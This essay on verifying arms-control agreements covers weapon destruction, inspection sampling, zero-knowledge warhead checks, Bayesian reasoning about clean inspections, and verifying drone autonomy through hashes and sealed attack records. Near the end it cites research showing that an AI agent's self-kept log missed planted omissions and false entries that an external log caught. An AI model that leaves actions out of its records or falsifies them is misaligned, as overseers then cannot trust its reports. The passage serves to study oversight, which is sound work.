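START I reduced strategic forces without abolishing them. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) therefore covers weapons that a state converts as well as those it destroys. For bombers, the parties could rely largely on satellites. At Davis-Monthan, American crews cut up 365 B-52s, at first by dropping a 13,000-pound steel blade on them from a crane, and left the pieces in the desert for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph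 them. Satellite photography suits an aircraft with a 56-metre wingspan, but it would not work for artillery shells.

Destroying chemical weapons took much longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to convert the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for weapons. It rules out older methods such as dumping at sea, burial and burning in open pits. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the destruction plants while they were running. The OPCW (2023) has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States destroyed the last declared munition at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW confirmed this the same day.

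The convention's original deadline was 2007, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The American effort took more than 30 years, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, and cost about $40 billion, compared with early army estimates of less than $2 billion. Some rockets contained nerve agent, explosive and propellant in one casing, and many leaked. People living near the depots feared the smoke from incinerators, so the government had to develop plants in Kentucky and Colorado that broke down the agent with water and chemicals.

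These delays did the convention little harm. Inspectors could see that the declared stocks were shrinking. A missed deadline is more worrying when the owner still wants the weapon, but the United States had no obvious military reason to keep shells it considered obsolete.

The Mine Ban Treaty gives each state four years to destroy its landmines and has no inspectors. A government reports how many mines it had and how many it has destroyed, and it may invite diplomats or campaigners to watch. The treaty's parties can send a fact-finding mission to a state whose compliance they doubt, but they have preferred to ask questions. They have also agreed that governments should report any mines they discover after declaring destruction complete. Some states have taken far longer than four years. Belarus missed its 2008 deadline by nine years, mainly because it had inherited more than three million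 Soviet mines filled with a toxic liquid explosive.

Self-reporting is a reasonable choice for landmines. A few thousand hidden mines would not change the balance between two armies, so few governments would pay for inspectors to look for them. The INF parties accepted foreign officers at their bases because a few hidden nuclear missiles might change that balance.

### How many items to inspect

Inspectors facing a large stockpile can examine a random sample of it. Suppose a state declares 1,000 chemical shells but has hidden 20 real ones elsewhere and put dummies in their place. The inspectors will expose the fraud if their sample includes a dummy.

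Let N be the number of declared items, d the number of false ones and n the size of the sample. Any particular false item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all of them escape is therefore approximately (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors will accept a probability β of missing them all, they can set the two equal and solve for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With N = 1,000, d = 20 and β = 0.05, the twentieth root of 0.05 is about 0.861, so n is about 139. The exact calculation gives 138. The table shows how n changes with the number of false items.

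| False items among 1,000 | Items to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 20 | 139 |
| 100 | 30 |

Sampling can therefore catch large-scale cheating with little effort, but it is poor at catching a single false item. Negotiators have to decide how many missing weapons would matter. A small sample is enough if the number is in the hundreds, as it may be for artillery shells, but if it is one or two, as it may be for nuclear warheads, inspectors might as well examine every item.

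The number of items inspectors need to check depends more on the share that are false than on the size of the stockpile. If a state declares 10,000 shells and 2% are again false, the inspectors need to check about 149, only ten more than before.

The formula also assumes that inspectors choose items at random, that the host cannot swap items afterwards, and that inspectors recognise every false item they examine. If they recognise only 80% of false items, they need a sample of about 174 instead of 139.

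### Weapons missing from the list

A sample tests whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. If a state owns 1,200 shells, declares 1,000 and hides 200, inspectors can examine all 1,000 and find nothing wrong. A larger sample does not help, because inspectors can draw it only from the declared shells.

Inspections under the INF Treaty could miss undeclared missiles because inspectors could go only to specific sites. Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American inspection agency, admitted that the arrangement was not "an anytime/anywhere regime". American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy all 239 of the SS-23s it had declared, a type the treaty banned. In 1990, after those missiles had been destroyed, it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had SS-23s, which the Soviet Union had supplied earlier and left out of its declaration.

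Some chemical weapons declarations were also incomplete, so the 72,304 tonnes are only what states admitted to owning. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new authorities reported shells filled with mustard agent that he had not declared in 2004. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013 and gave them up for destruction, yet Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on opposition-held areas in 2017. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme.

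Proposals for AI agreements must address the same gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking a state's declared uses of large-scale computing from checking that it has no undeclared ones, including in hidden data centres.

### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

A treaty on warheads themselves would need inspectors to confirm that each object entering a dismantling plant is a real warhead. Otherwise a state could send in a dummy and keep the original. But measuring a warhead's radiation in detail could reveal how it is built, which no owner will allow.

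One answer is an information barrier, a sealed box containing a radiation detector and a small computer that shows the inspector only a green or a red light. The parties agree beforehand what green means, for example that the object contains more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype.

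Neither side has much reason to trust the box. The owner worries that it may store secret data, and the inspector worries that a hidden switch may turn the light green. A plain lump of plutonium of the right quality and mass would also pass the test.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example with marbles, an owner claims that two cups hold the same number, fewer than 100, but will not say how many. He prepares two buckets, each containing 100 marbles minus that number. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If the owner is honest, both buckets hold 100 and the inspector has not learned how many were in the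 cups.

If the cups differ, the owner can adjust the buckets to compensate, but this works only if the inspector pairs the cups and buckets as the owner expected. The owner has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3% chance of escaping it in all five.

In the warhead version, the cups are replaced by a reference warhead known to be genuine and the object under test. The inspector fires neutrons through each object at a bank of detectors. The owner has secretly preloaded each detector with a count that a real warhead would bring up to an agreed total. If that total is 1,000 and a detector should register 300 neutrons behind a real warhead, the owner preloads it with 700. A genuine object brings the total to 1,000, give or take about 32 for random variation. A dummy that lets 450 neutrons through brings it to 1,150, well outside that range. The inspector decides which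 set of detectors goes with which object, so the owner cannot safely prepare a special set for the dummy.

The proposed detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. They need no electronics, so neither side has to worry about tampered software. Glaser and his colleagues tested the idea in simulations. In 2016, a team including Glaser and Goldston used it to distinguish arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, but no treaty has used it yet.

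The method shows only that two objects match, so it works only if the reference warhead is real. If the reference is a dummy, a matching dummy will pass. Inspectors could pick the reference at random from missiles on duty, since a state is unlikely to rely on fake warheads to defend itself. They would then have to keep it under seal and guard between tests.

### How hard it is to rebuild

Irreversibility measures how much time and money a state would need to rebuild what it has destroyed. Cutting up a missile makes it useless, but the state still has the designs, the engineers and often the factory.

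The INF Treaty eliminated the American land-based version of the Tomahawk cruise missile but let the navy keep its sea-based version. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). On 18 August the United States fired a Tomahawk from a launcher on land. It had not yet rebuilt a force, which takes far longer than one test, but it could still make the weapon.

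Converted weapons are easier to restore to their original use than destroyed ones. Under New START, the United States disabled some submarine launch tubes and converted some B-52s to carry only conventional weapons. Russia complained that American crews could undo the changes. The complaint suited Moscow politically, but the concern is reasonable for any weapon that a state modifies and keeps.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the INF Treaty by requiring states to destroy their production plants or convert them to permitted uses. States declared 97 plants, and the OPCW has confirmed that all of them have been destroyed or converted. A country with a modern chemical industry could still build a new one. Landmines are even easier to make. Finland destroyed about a million by the end of 2015, left the Mine Ban Treaty in January 2026, and can replace them with ordinary industrial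 skills.

Expertise fades if nobody uses it. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material codenamed Fogbank to refurbish an old warhead, but it had closed the plant, kept few records of the process and lost most of the people who understood it. Relearning the process cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the work by about a year. A poorer state without the same money and laboratories might have taken much longer.

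Destruction lasts longest when it removes an ingredient that is slow to replace. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it as fuel for American power stations. To reverse this, Russia would have to enrich uranium again, which takes large plants and a lot of work.

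## Checking that nothing is being built

Inspectors who search for a hidden weapons programme and find nothing may have missed it. A clean inspection is still evidence that there is no programme, but its value depends on how suspicious people were beforehand and how likely the inspectors were to find a programme if there was one.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden programme, and that an inspection would find an existing programme 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 would have programmes. Inspectors would catch 60 of these and miss 40. They would also find nothing in the 900 states without programmes, so 940 states would get a clean result, and 40 of those would have hidden programmes. A clean inspection therefore lowers the chance of a hidden programme from 10% to 40/940, or about 4.3%.

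The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If p is the probability before the inspection and d is the chance of detection, the probability after a clean result is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Three clean inspections lower the figure to 0.7% if each has an independent 60% chance of finding a hidden programme. But if all three teams would miss it for the same reason, such as a tunnel none of them knows about, the later visits add nothing and the figure stays at 4.3%. Most real inspections fall somewhere between these extremes, so a different method, such as checking customs records, will often add more than another visit of the same kind.

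| Suspicion beforehand | After one clean inspection | After three independent clean inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 29% | 6% |
| 80% | 62% | 20% |

Two governments can read the same clean reports and still disagree, because one was more suspicious to begin with. They may also disagree about the 60% chance of detection. For familiar weapons, researchers can look at programmes that later came to light and count how many inspectors had found. No such record exists for a weapon nobody has made, so the chance of detection is a guess. Someone who thinks a state can hide almost anything will put it near zero, and then no number of clean reports will make much difference.

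### Telling weapons from civilian technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology affect how hard it is to verify limits on it. The first is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, but many military drones look like civilian drones. Distinguishability depends on a technology's size and appearance, whether the military and civilian versions share a development path, where each is deployed, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

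The other feature is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets carry warheads and launch satellites but do little else, whereas ships have many uses. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 weapon technologies. They counted some more than once because the technologies changed over time, which gave 29 episodes.

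| Technology | Examples | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology before 1970 | Limits, with various forms of checking |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Limits checked from a distance or by restricted inspections |
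| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; space technology since 1970; biotechnology since 1953 | Almost nothing, apart from a biological weapons treaty without verification |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. Their most detailed evidence comes from space weapons. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections would expose sensitive information. That administration had its own reasons to stress the difficulties,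 but President Carter's officials had met the same problem while seeking a ban.

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, which is a little generous. They count lasers as a case in which states rely on their own intelligence to check compliance, although the blinding laser protocol has no arrangements for checking it. They also give modern biological and chemical weapons the same scores on both features, yet place them in different groups. They argue that this is because the chemical industry was already heavily regulated by the 1990s and had few valuable secrets left, whereas biotechnology companies had many. That is plausible, but it suggests that the value of an industry's secrets matters more than how widely people use its products.

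Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights and refused the inspections that Washington wanted. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and limits on missiles followed. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes it to better satellites. Both changes probably helped, but detection was not the only obstacle, since American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities by 1962.

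Negotiators can sometimes create such a difference themselves, as they did with the ABM Treaty's rule on where to put early-warning radars.

### What else inspectors might learn

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive, because the transparency needed to reveal cheating may also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

Their mathematical model has one state that may arm secretly and another that watches it. In each period, a cheating state spends k on the weapon and has a probability λ of completing it. If it does not finish, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. Let G be how much better off the cheat is with the weapon than after being caught, and S the value of the agreement that it can lose. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the state will comply if:

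(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss from exposure, either because the other state detects the work or because the finished weapon becomes obvious. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With the invented values λ = 0.05, G = 100, k = 0.5 and S = 20, the other state needs at least an 18% chance of detecting the work in each period. If the cheat can work three times as fast (λ = 0.15), the required chance rises to 68%, which calls for much closer monitoring.

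This condition sets the minimum amount of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because the watching state might learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. Without that maximum, states in the model could always agree on some level of inspection, however tempting it was to cheat. The model leaves out false alarms, so its monitors sometimes miss a violation but never accuse an innocent state.

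Historical records show that governments worried about this. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which its political head called the "bareness of the cupboard". Limits on large warships had been easier to accept because spies could count the hulls in the shipyards. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same rights in America. The compromise included the restricted monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory.

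### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins held for hostile purposes, but its negotiators deliberately left out verification. The Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspections. The United States had already decided to end its own programme, which it thought had little military value, and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

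The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme, hiding much of it in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it, and some respected scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

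The convention made the Soviet programme illegal and gave other governments more standing to demand that Russia end it, though it did not give them early warning. It therefore seems too harsh to suggest, as Vaynman and Volpe do, that no treaty might have been better than one with such poor compliance.

From 1995 to 2001, states negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise the role of the technology, since equipment that could make weapons had spread almost everywhere and biotechnology companies opposed inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, agrees that the technology made agreement harder but also points to ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality,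 defensive research and export controls.

The failure probably had both causes. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so a short visit may reveal very little about its purpose. But chemical plants also have both civilian and military uses, and governments still persuaded the chemical industry to accept inspectors. Disputes over export controls also had little to do with whether inspectors could recognise a weapons laboratory.

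### The talks of 2025 and 2026

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The United States had resisted binding verification for decades, and Russia called the proposal "brilliant". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) argued that diplomats should use this political signal even if the technical idea was weak. But Fluegel noted that none of the experts in the article expected AI to solve the problem alone, and that some increasingly doubted whether anyone could verify compliance with the convention at all.

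The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a veteran of the convention's meetings, was more sceptical. The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no government document explained it. On 15 December Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested at a lunchtime event in Geneva that AI could help states complete their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and improve screening of synthetic DNA orders. He did not mention AI when he turned to verification at the end.

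The sceptics have been right so far. AI could probably help analysts search trade records and scientific papers for suspicious patterns, which would raise the chance of detection somewhat. But it cannot reveal what happens in a laboratory that keeps its work off the internet. A program that searches thousands of legitimate laboratories for a few illegal ones would also produce many false alarms unless it was extremely accurate.

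A working group set up in 2022 is still discussing how to strengthen the convention. One draft proposal would create another group to develop measures for compliance and verification, possibly including legally binding ones. The working group failed to finish in December 2025, and the annual meeting that followed lasted only one day because Russia blocked its agenda. In August 2026 the working group still had much to do before a December deadline, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That session ended with a procedural report. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) notes that the secretariat circulated a seventh revision of the draft the following week. If states adopt it, they will mainly be agreeing to more talks about verification.

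### South Africa opens its records

South Africa secretly built six simple nuclear bombs, most of them in the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme, and workers took the bombs apart and destroyed most of the design documents before the country joined the NPT in July 1991. The government then declared its nuclear material to the IAEA but did not yet admit that some of it had come from bombs. De Klerk announced this in March 1993 and invited inspectors to examine the former programme.

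The inspectors had no bombs to count, so they tried to work out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever produced. About 0.711% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount of product with a higher share of this isotope and a large amount of waste with a lower share. Inspectors who know how much uranium went in and how much of the isotope is left in the waste can estimate how much product the plant made.

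The estimate is sensitive to small errors in measuring the waste. Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium to make a product containing 90% uranium-235. It has made about 347 kilograms of product if the waste contains 0.40% uranium-235, but about 403 kilograms if the waste contains 0.35%. The difference of 56 kilograms is roughly what one South African bomb needed. These figures are illustrative, but the real inspectors faced the same problem. Their first calculations suggested a discrepancy, which they narrowed with help from the plant's staff and years of operating records.

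IAEA inspectors also interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, visited the buildings where they had worked, and watched workers fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. The IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. It could not rule out a small error in the uranium figures, but the records, buildings and interviews were consistent with one another.

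The inspectors succeeded largely because the government wanted to be believed. It opened its records and had no reason to fear that inspectors were helping to overthrow it. Nuclear technology also made inspection easier, because uranium leaves a physical trail and inspectors could learn about the bomb programme without learning much about the rest of the army. A state that has never had a programme can be equally open, but it has no old production records to support its claim.

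### Iraq and the missing proof

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. IAEA inspectors handled the nuclear programme, and a UN special commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 filled and unfilled chemical munitions and of Iraq's main biological weapons plant. Inspectors left in 1998, returned in November 2002, and left again just before the American-led invasion in March 2003.

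In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its hidden weapons without inspectors present or proper records. When it later said that these weapons no longer existed, it was often telling the truth but could not prove it.

Iraq also lied about its biological programme until 1995. That year UNSCOM established that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have needed. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents into bombs and missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discoveries to this defection, which underrates the inspectors. Kamel also told the UN that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991, but Western governments gave much less weight to that part of his account.

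The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found that it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's continued obstruction of inspections to Saddam's fear for his life. The United States was encouraging plots against him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived, which were large enough to conceal weapons work. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

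Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Suppose they began with a 50% chance that Iraq had a hidden programme, and thought that a guilty government would block a search of a palace 90% of the time. If they thought an innocent government would block it only 10% of the time, a refusal would raise their estimate to 90%. But if they realised that an innocent dictator who feared a coup would refuse 80% of the time, it would rise only to 53%.

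In 2002 the US intelligence community concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had hidden its weapons programs well in the past, so analysts were not surprised to find little evidence. An analyst who is 80% sure that a program exists, and who thinks a search has only a 5% chance of finding it if it does, will still be 79% sure after the search finds nothing. This reasoning is sound if the two numbers are right, but it makes it almost impossible for a country to show that it has no program.

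The war might well have happened even if Iraq could have accepted full inspections safely, although Coe and Vaynman conclude otherwise. In the last months before the invasion, Iraq admitted inspectors again, including to presidential sites. They carried out more than 700 inspections and found no active programme, but the United States still invaded. It had made Saddam's removal official policy in 1998, so he had little assurance that cooperation would save him.

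### What inspectors look for instead

Inspectors look for what a weapon's developers would need and for the traces that development would leave, because they seldom expect to find a finished weapon.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People | In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American research on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals, and guessed that it had become secret | Researchers change subjects or join private companies |
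| Purchases | Iraq's imports of growth medium | Poor planning, corruption or a real civilian need |
| Test sites | A Soviet satellite detected South Africa's Kalahari test site in 1977 | Mining or scientific drilling |
| Safety measures | Vaccinated staff, sealed rooms and decontamination equipment suggest work on dangerous germs | Vaccine makers and defensive laboratories need the same things |
| Whistleblowers | Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat | The source is mistaken, or invents a story for money or asylum |

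Each of these signs has misled somebody. Before the 2003 invasion, American analysts thought certain tanker trucks in Iraq were decontamination vehicles for chemical weapons. They saw more of the trucks in 2002, partly because satellites were photographing the sites more often, and inferred that activity had increased. Iraq bought strong aluminium tubes for artillery rockets, but the purchase looked like preparation for enriching uranium. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented a story about mobile biological laboratories, and the US secretary of state repeated it to the Security Council.

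False alarms are a particular problem when few states are cheating. Suppose inspectors check 100 states, two of which have hidden programmes, and that they detect a real programme 60% of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent state 5% of the time. They will raise on average about one correct alarm and five false ones. A single suspicious sign should therefore lead to further questions before anyone makes an accusation. Several signs are much stronger evidence, unless they all come from the same defector or rest on the same assumption.

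These signs will be less reliable for a weapon that nobody has made. Inspectors know what people buy for a uranium enrichment plant because they have seen many such plants. For a new weapon, they would have to guess which skills and supplies its developers need, and developers who used a different method might leave none of the expected signs.

### How much doubt to accept

Inspectors can estimate the remaining risk, but governments have to decide how much to tolerate. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about uncertainty and espionage, not the result of a technical calculation. The two sides gave up and left underground tests out of the treaty.

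Opponents of an agreement can exploit the same uncertainty. Estimates of how easily a state could muffle an underground nuclear test, for example, depended on assumptions about geology and construction. Critics of a test ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and argued that any remaining risk was unacceptable. Negotiators can limit such arguments by agreeing early what size of violation inspectors must be able to find, how quickly and with what probability. Daley recommends that each side's experts test the proposed methods together before governments commit to a position. Scientists took about twenty years to do this for the nuclear test ban.

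## Inspecting weapons whose forbidden feature is software

A drone that can either fire on an operator's orders or find and attack targets by itself uses the same airframe, camera, radio and missiles in both modes, so an inspector who walks around it cannot tell whether it has the autonomous mode. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link is presumably meant to act on its own. A vehicle with a radio link may still be able to act on its own.

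Researchers have proposed banning a wider class of weapon that inspectors can recognise, inspecting only the software that fires the weapon, checking sealed records after each attack, and examining wreckage. These proposals require very different kinds of access.

### Banning every armed drone

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that the easiest ban to verify would cover all armed vehicles without a crew, whether or not a person controls them. Inspectors would visit bases and watch exercises, as they did under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. They would look for machine guns, bomb bays and hard points, the fittings under a wing or fuselage that hold weapons. They would not have to read any code, because an armed drone would be illegal whatever its software did.

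Altmann, a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, does not expect states to agree to this. About 40 countries already own armed drones and about 30 make them. Checking for visible features also works better for large aircraft than for small ones. A soldier can attach a grenade to a commercial quadcopter in minutes without adding a bomb bay.

### Inspecting only the part that fires

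Armies are very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read all the software in a combat drone, and the inspectors might not understand it anyway. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes dividing the drone by subsystem (navigation, fuel, communications, weapons release and so on). States would open a few subsystems to inspection as "verification zones". The rest would be "quarantine zones", which would stay closed and which inspectors would assume contain AI.

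For the two-mode drone, the inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The states agree that weapons release is a verification zone.
2. The inspector reads the code of that subsystem and confirms that it contains no AI.
3. She traces every route by which it can receive an instruction to fire.
4. If any route starts in a quarantine zone, the drone fails. If every route leads back through open subsystems to a human operator, it passes.

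Engineers could make the third step easier by forcing all instructions through a checkpoint, a short program that accepts orders only from approved sources. It might let navigation software pass on a target's coordinates but block it from sending the order to fire. Engineers could also leave out the wiring between the weapon and any closed subsystem that should not control it.

The owner can keep its secret technology in the closed zones, which makes the proposal more acceptable than a full inspection. But Mittelsteadt concedes that the subsystems of existing drones are often too interconnected to separate, so states would have to phase in the design as they bought new drones. Opening part of the code might also help an enemy hack it.

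The proposal has two further weaknesses. A checkpoint shows which channel an order came through, but a program at the ground station could send the same signal as an operator pressing a button, so the inspection would have to include the ground station. The method also depends on the weapon being separate from the rest of the drone. Many small drones attack by flying into the target and exploding, so the attack uses the steering, the camera and the target recognition software, which are the parts an owner most wants to keep closed to inspectors.

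Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips, which do the calculations AI needs faster than ordinary processors. He expects large, fast drones to depend on these chips but acknowledges that small drones might manage without them. A piloted drone may also carry an AI chip for navigation. Inspectors can therefore use the chips to decide which drones to examine more closely, but not to determine whether a drone is legal.

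### From the inspected code to the running code

Even if the inspector finds nothing wrong, the owner may have shown her different code from what the drone runs, may load new software the next day, or may replace the whole computer.

Reproducible builds help with the first of these tricks. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Two translations of the same source often differ in trivial ways, such as a date the compiler inserts. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. The inspector can compile the source she has read and compare the result with the file on the drone. This works less well for a trained AI model, because its weights are numbers that nobody can read like source code. A match shows that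 the drone carries the same model, but it doesn't show what the model will do.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Mittelsteadt notes that one common hash function reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. An inspector can keep the hash of the approved software and compute it again on her next visit to check for alterations. The hash does not reveal the code, so the owner loses no secrets. Mittelsteadt imagines a device on a drone that would periodically compute and broadcast the hash.

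A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but the computer may be running a different file. If the owner also controls the device that reports the hash, the owner could program it to repeat the expected answer. An army at war may also have a legitimate reason to change its drones' software every few weeks, to cope with new jamming. Each change produces a new hash, and the inspector cannot tell from the hash whether the change was allowed.

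Hardware locks are meant to ensure or prove that the software running on a device is the approved version. With secure boot, a chip checks at start-up that the software carries an approved digital signature and blocks anything else. Baker and colleagues describe chips that could also sign certificates stating which code produced a given result. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might use such hardware to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. The lock must also withstand tampering by an owner with skilled engineers and years of private access to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a sealed enclosure that erases its secret keys, or permanently blows a fuse, if somebody tries to open it.

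Baker and colleagues warn that making chips tamper-proof is still a major technical challenge. It would be harder in a drone, since shrapnel damage can look like tampering and no commander wants a weapon that disables itself when hit. The owner could also leave the locked computer alone and connect the weapon to another one. Locks make cheating slower and more expensive, but inspectors would still have to check the wiring.

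Mittelsteadt's last suggestion is to monitor the faint electromagnetic radiation that a drone's computer gives off. A sensor trained on the drone's normal pattern would report any deviation. In research funded by the US military, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits and radar jamming also alter the pattern. Drones often fly where there is jamming, so the sensor would probably raise many false alarms in wartime.

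### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider it virtually impossible to verify that a drone has no autonomous mode. They propose to check instead whether a person ordered each attack. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who favour a ban, and Altmann's 2024 article describes much the same scheme:

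1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the operator's hands, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The recording runs from just before the target is selected until shortly after the order to fire.
2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", a device whose design everyone knows, computes the record's hash and stores it with the time of the order. The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier".
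3. Another glass box on the drone detects the launch and stores its time, along with a hash of the drone's own data. The console sends its identifier to this box, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the identifiers. They do not see the records.
5. If another state challenges an attack, or the organisation selects it at random, the owner hands over the records. The organisation computes their hashes and compares them with the ones it already holds.

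The hash commits the state to one version of events, because the hashes will not match if it later edits a single frame of the video. Altmann expects the organisation to wait some months, but not much more than a year, before asking for a record, so that the contents no longer help an enemy. He thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. For drones that explode with their target, the aircraft would have to send its data to the console before impact.

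The organisation's database would need better protection than Gubrud and Altmann imply. They say that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes, but the identifiers also include times. An enemy could use those to count a state's attacks and see when its drones were busiest.

A hash also cannot show whether a record was accurate when the box sealed it, or whether every attack has a record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes this limit for software that acts on a user's behalf, where leaving an action out of a log does not invalidate the signatures on the other entries. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries. A hash-protected log kept by the software's own control program revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that program revealed all 28. The box on the drone is therefore essential,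 provided that it detects launches itself instead of relying on the weapon to report them.

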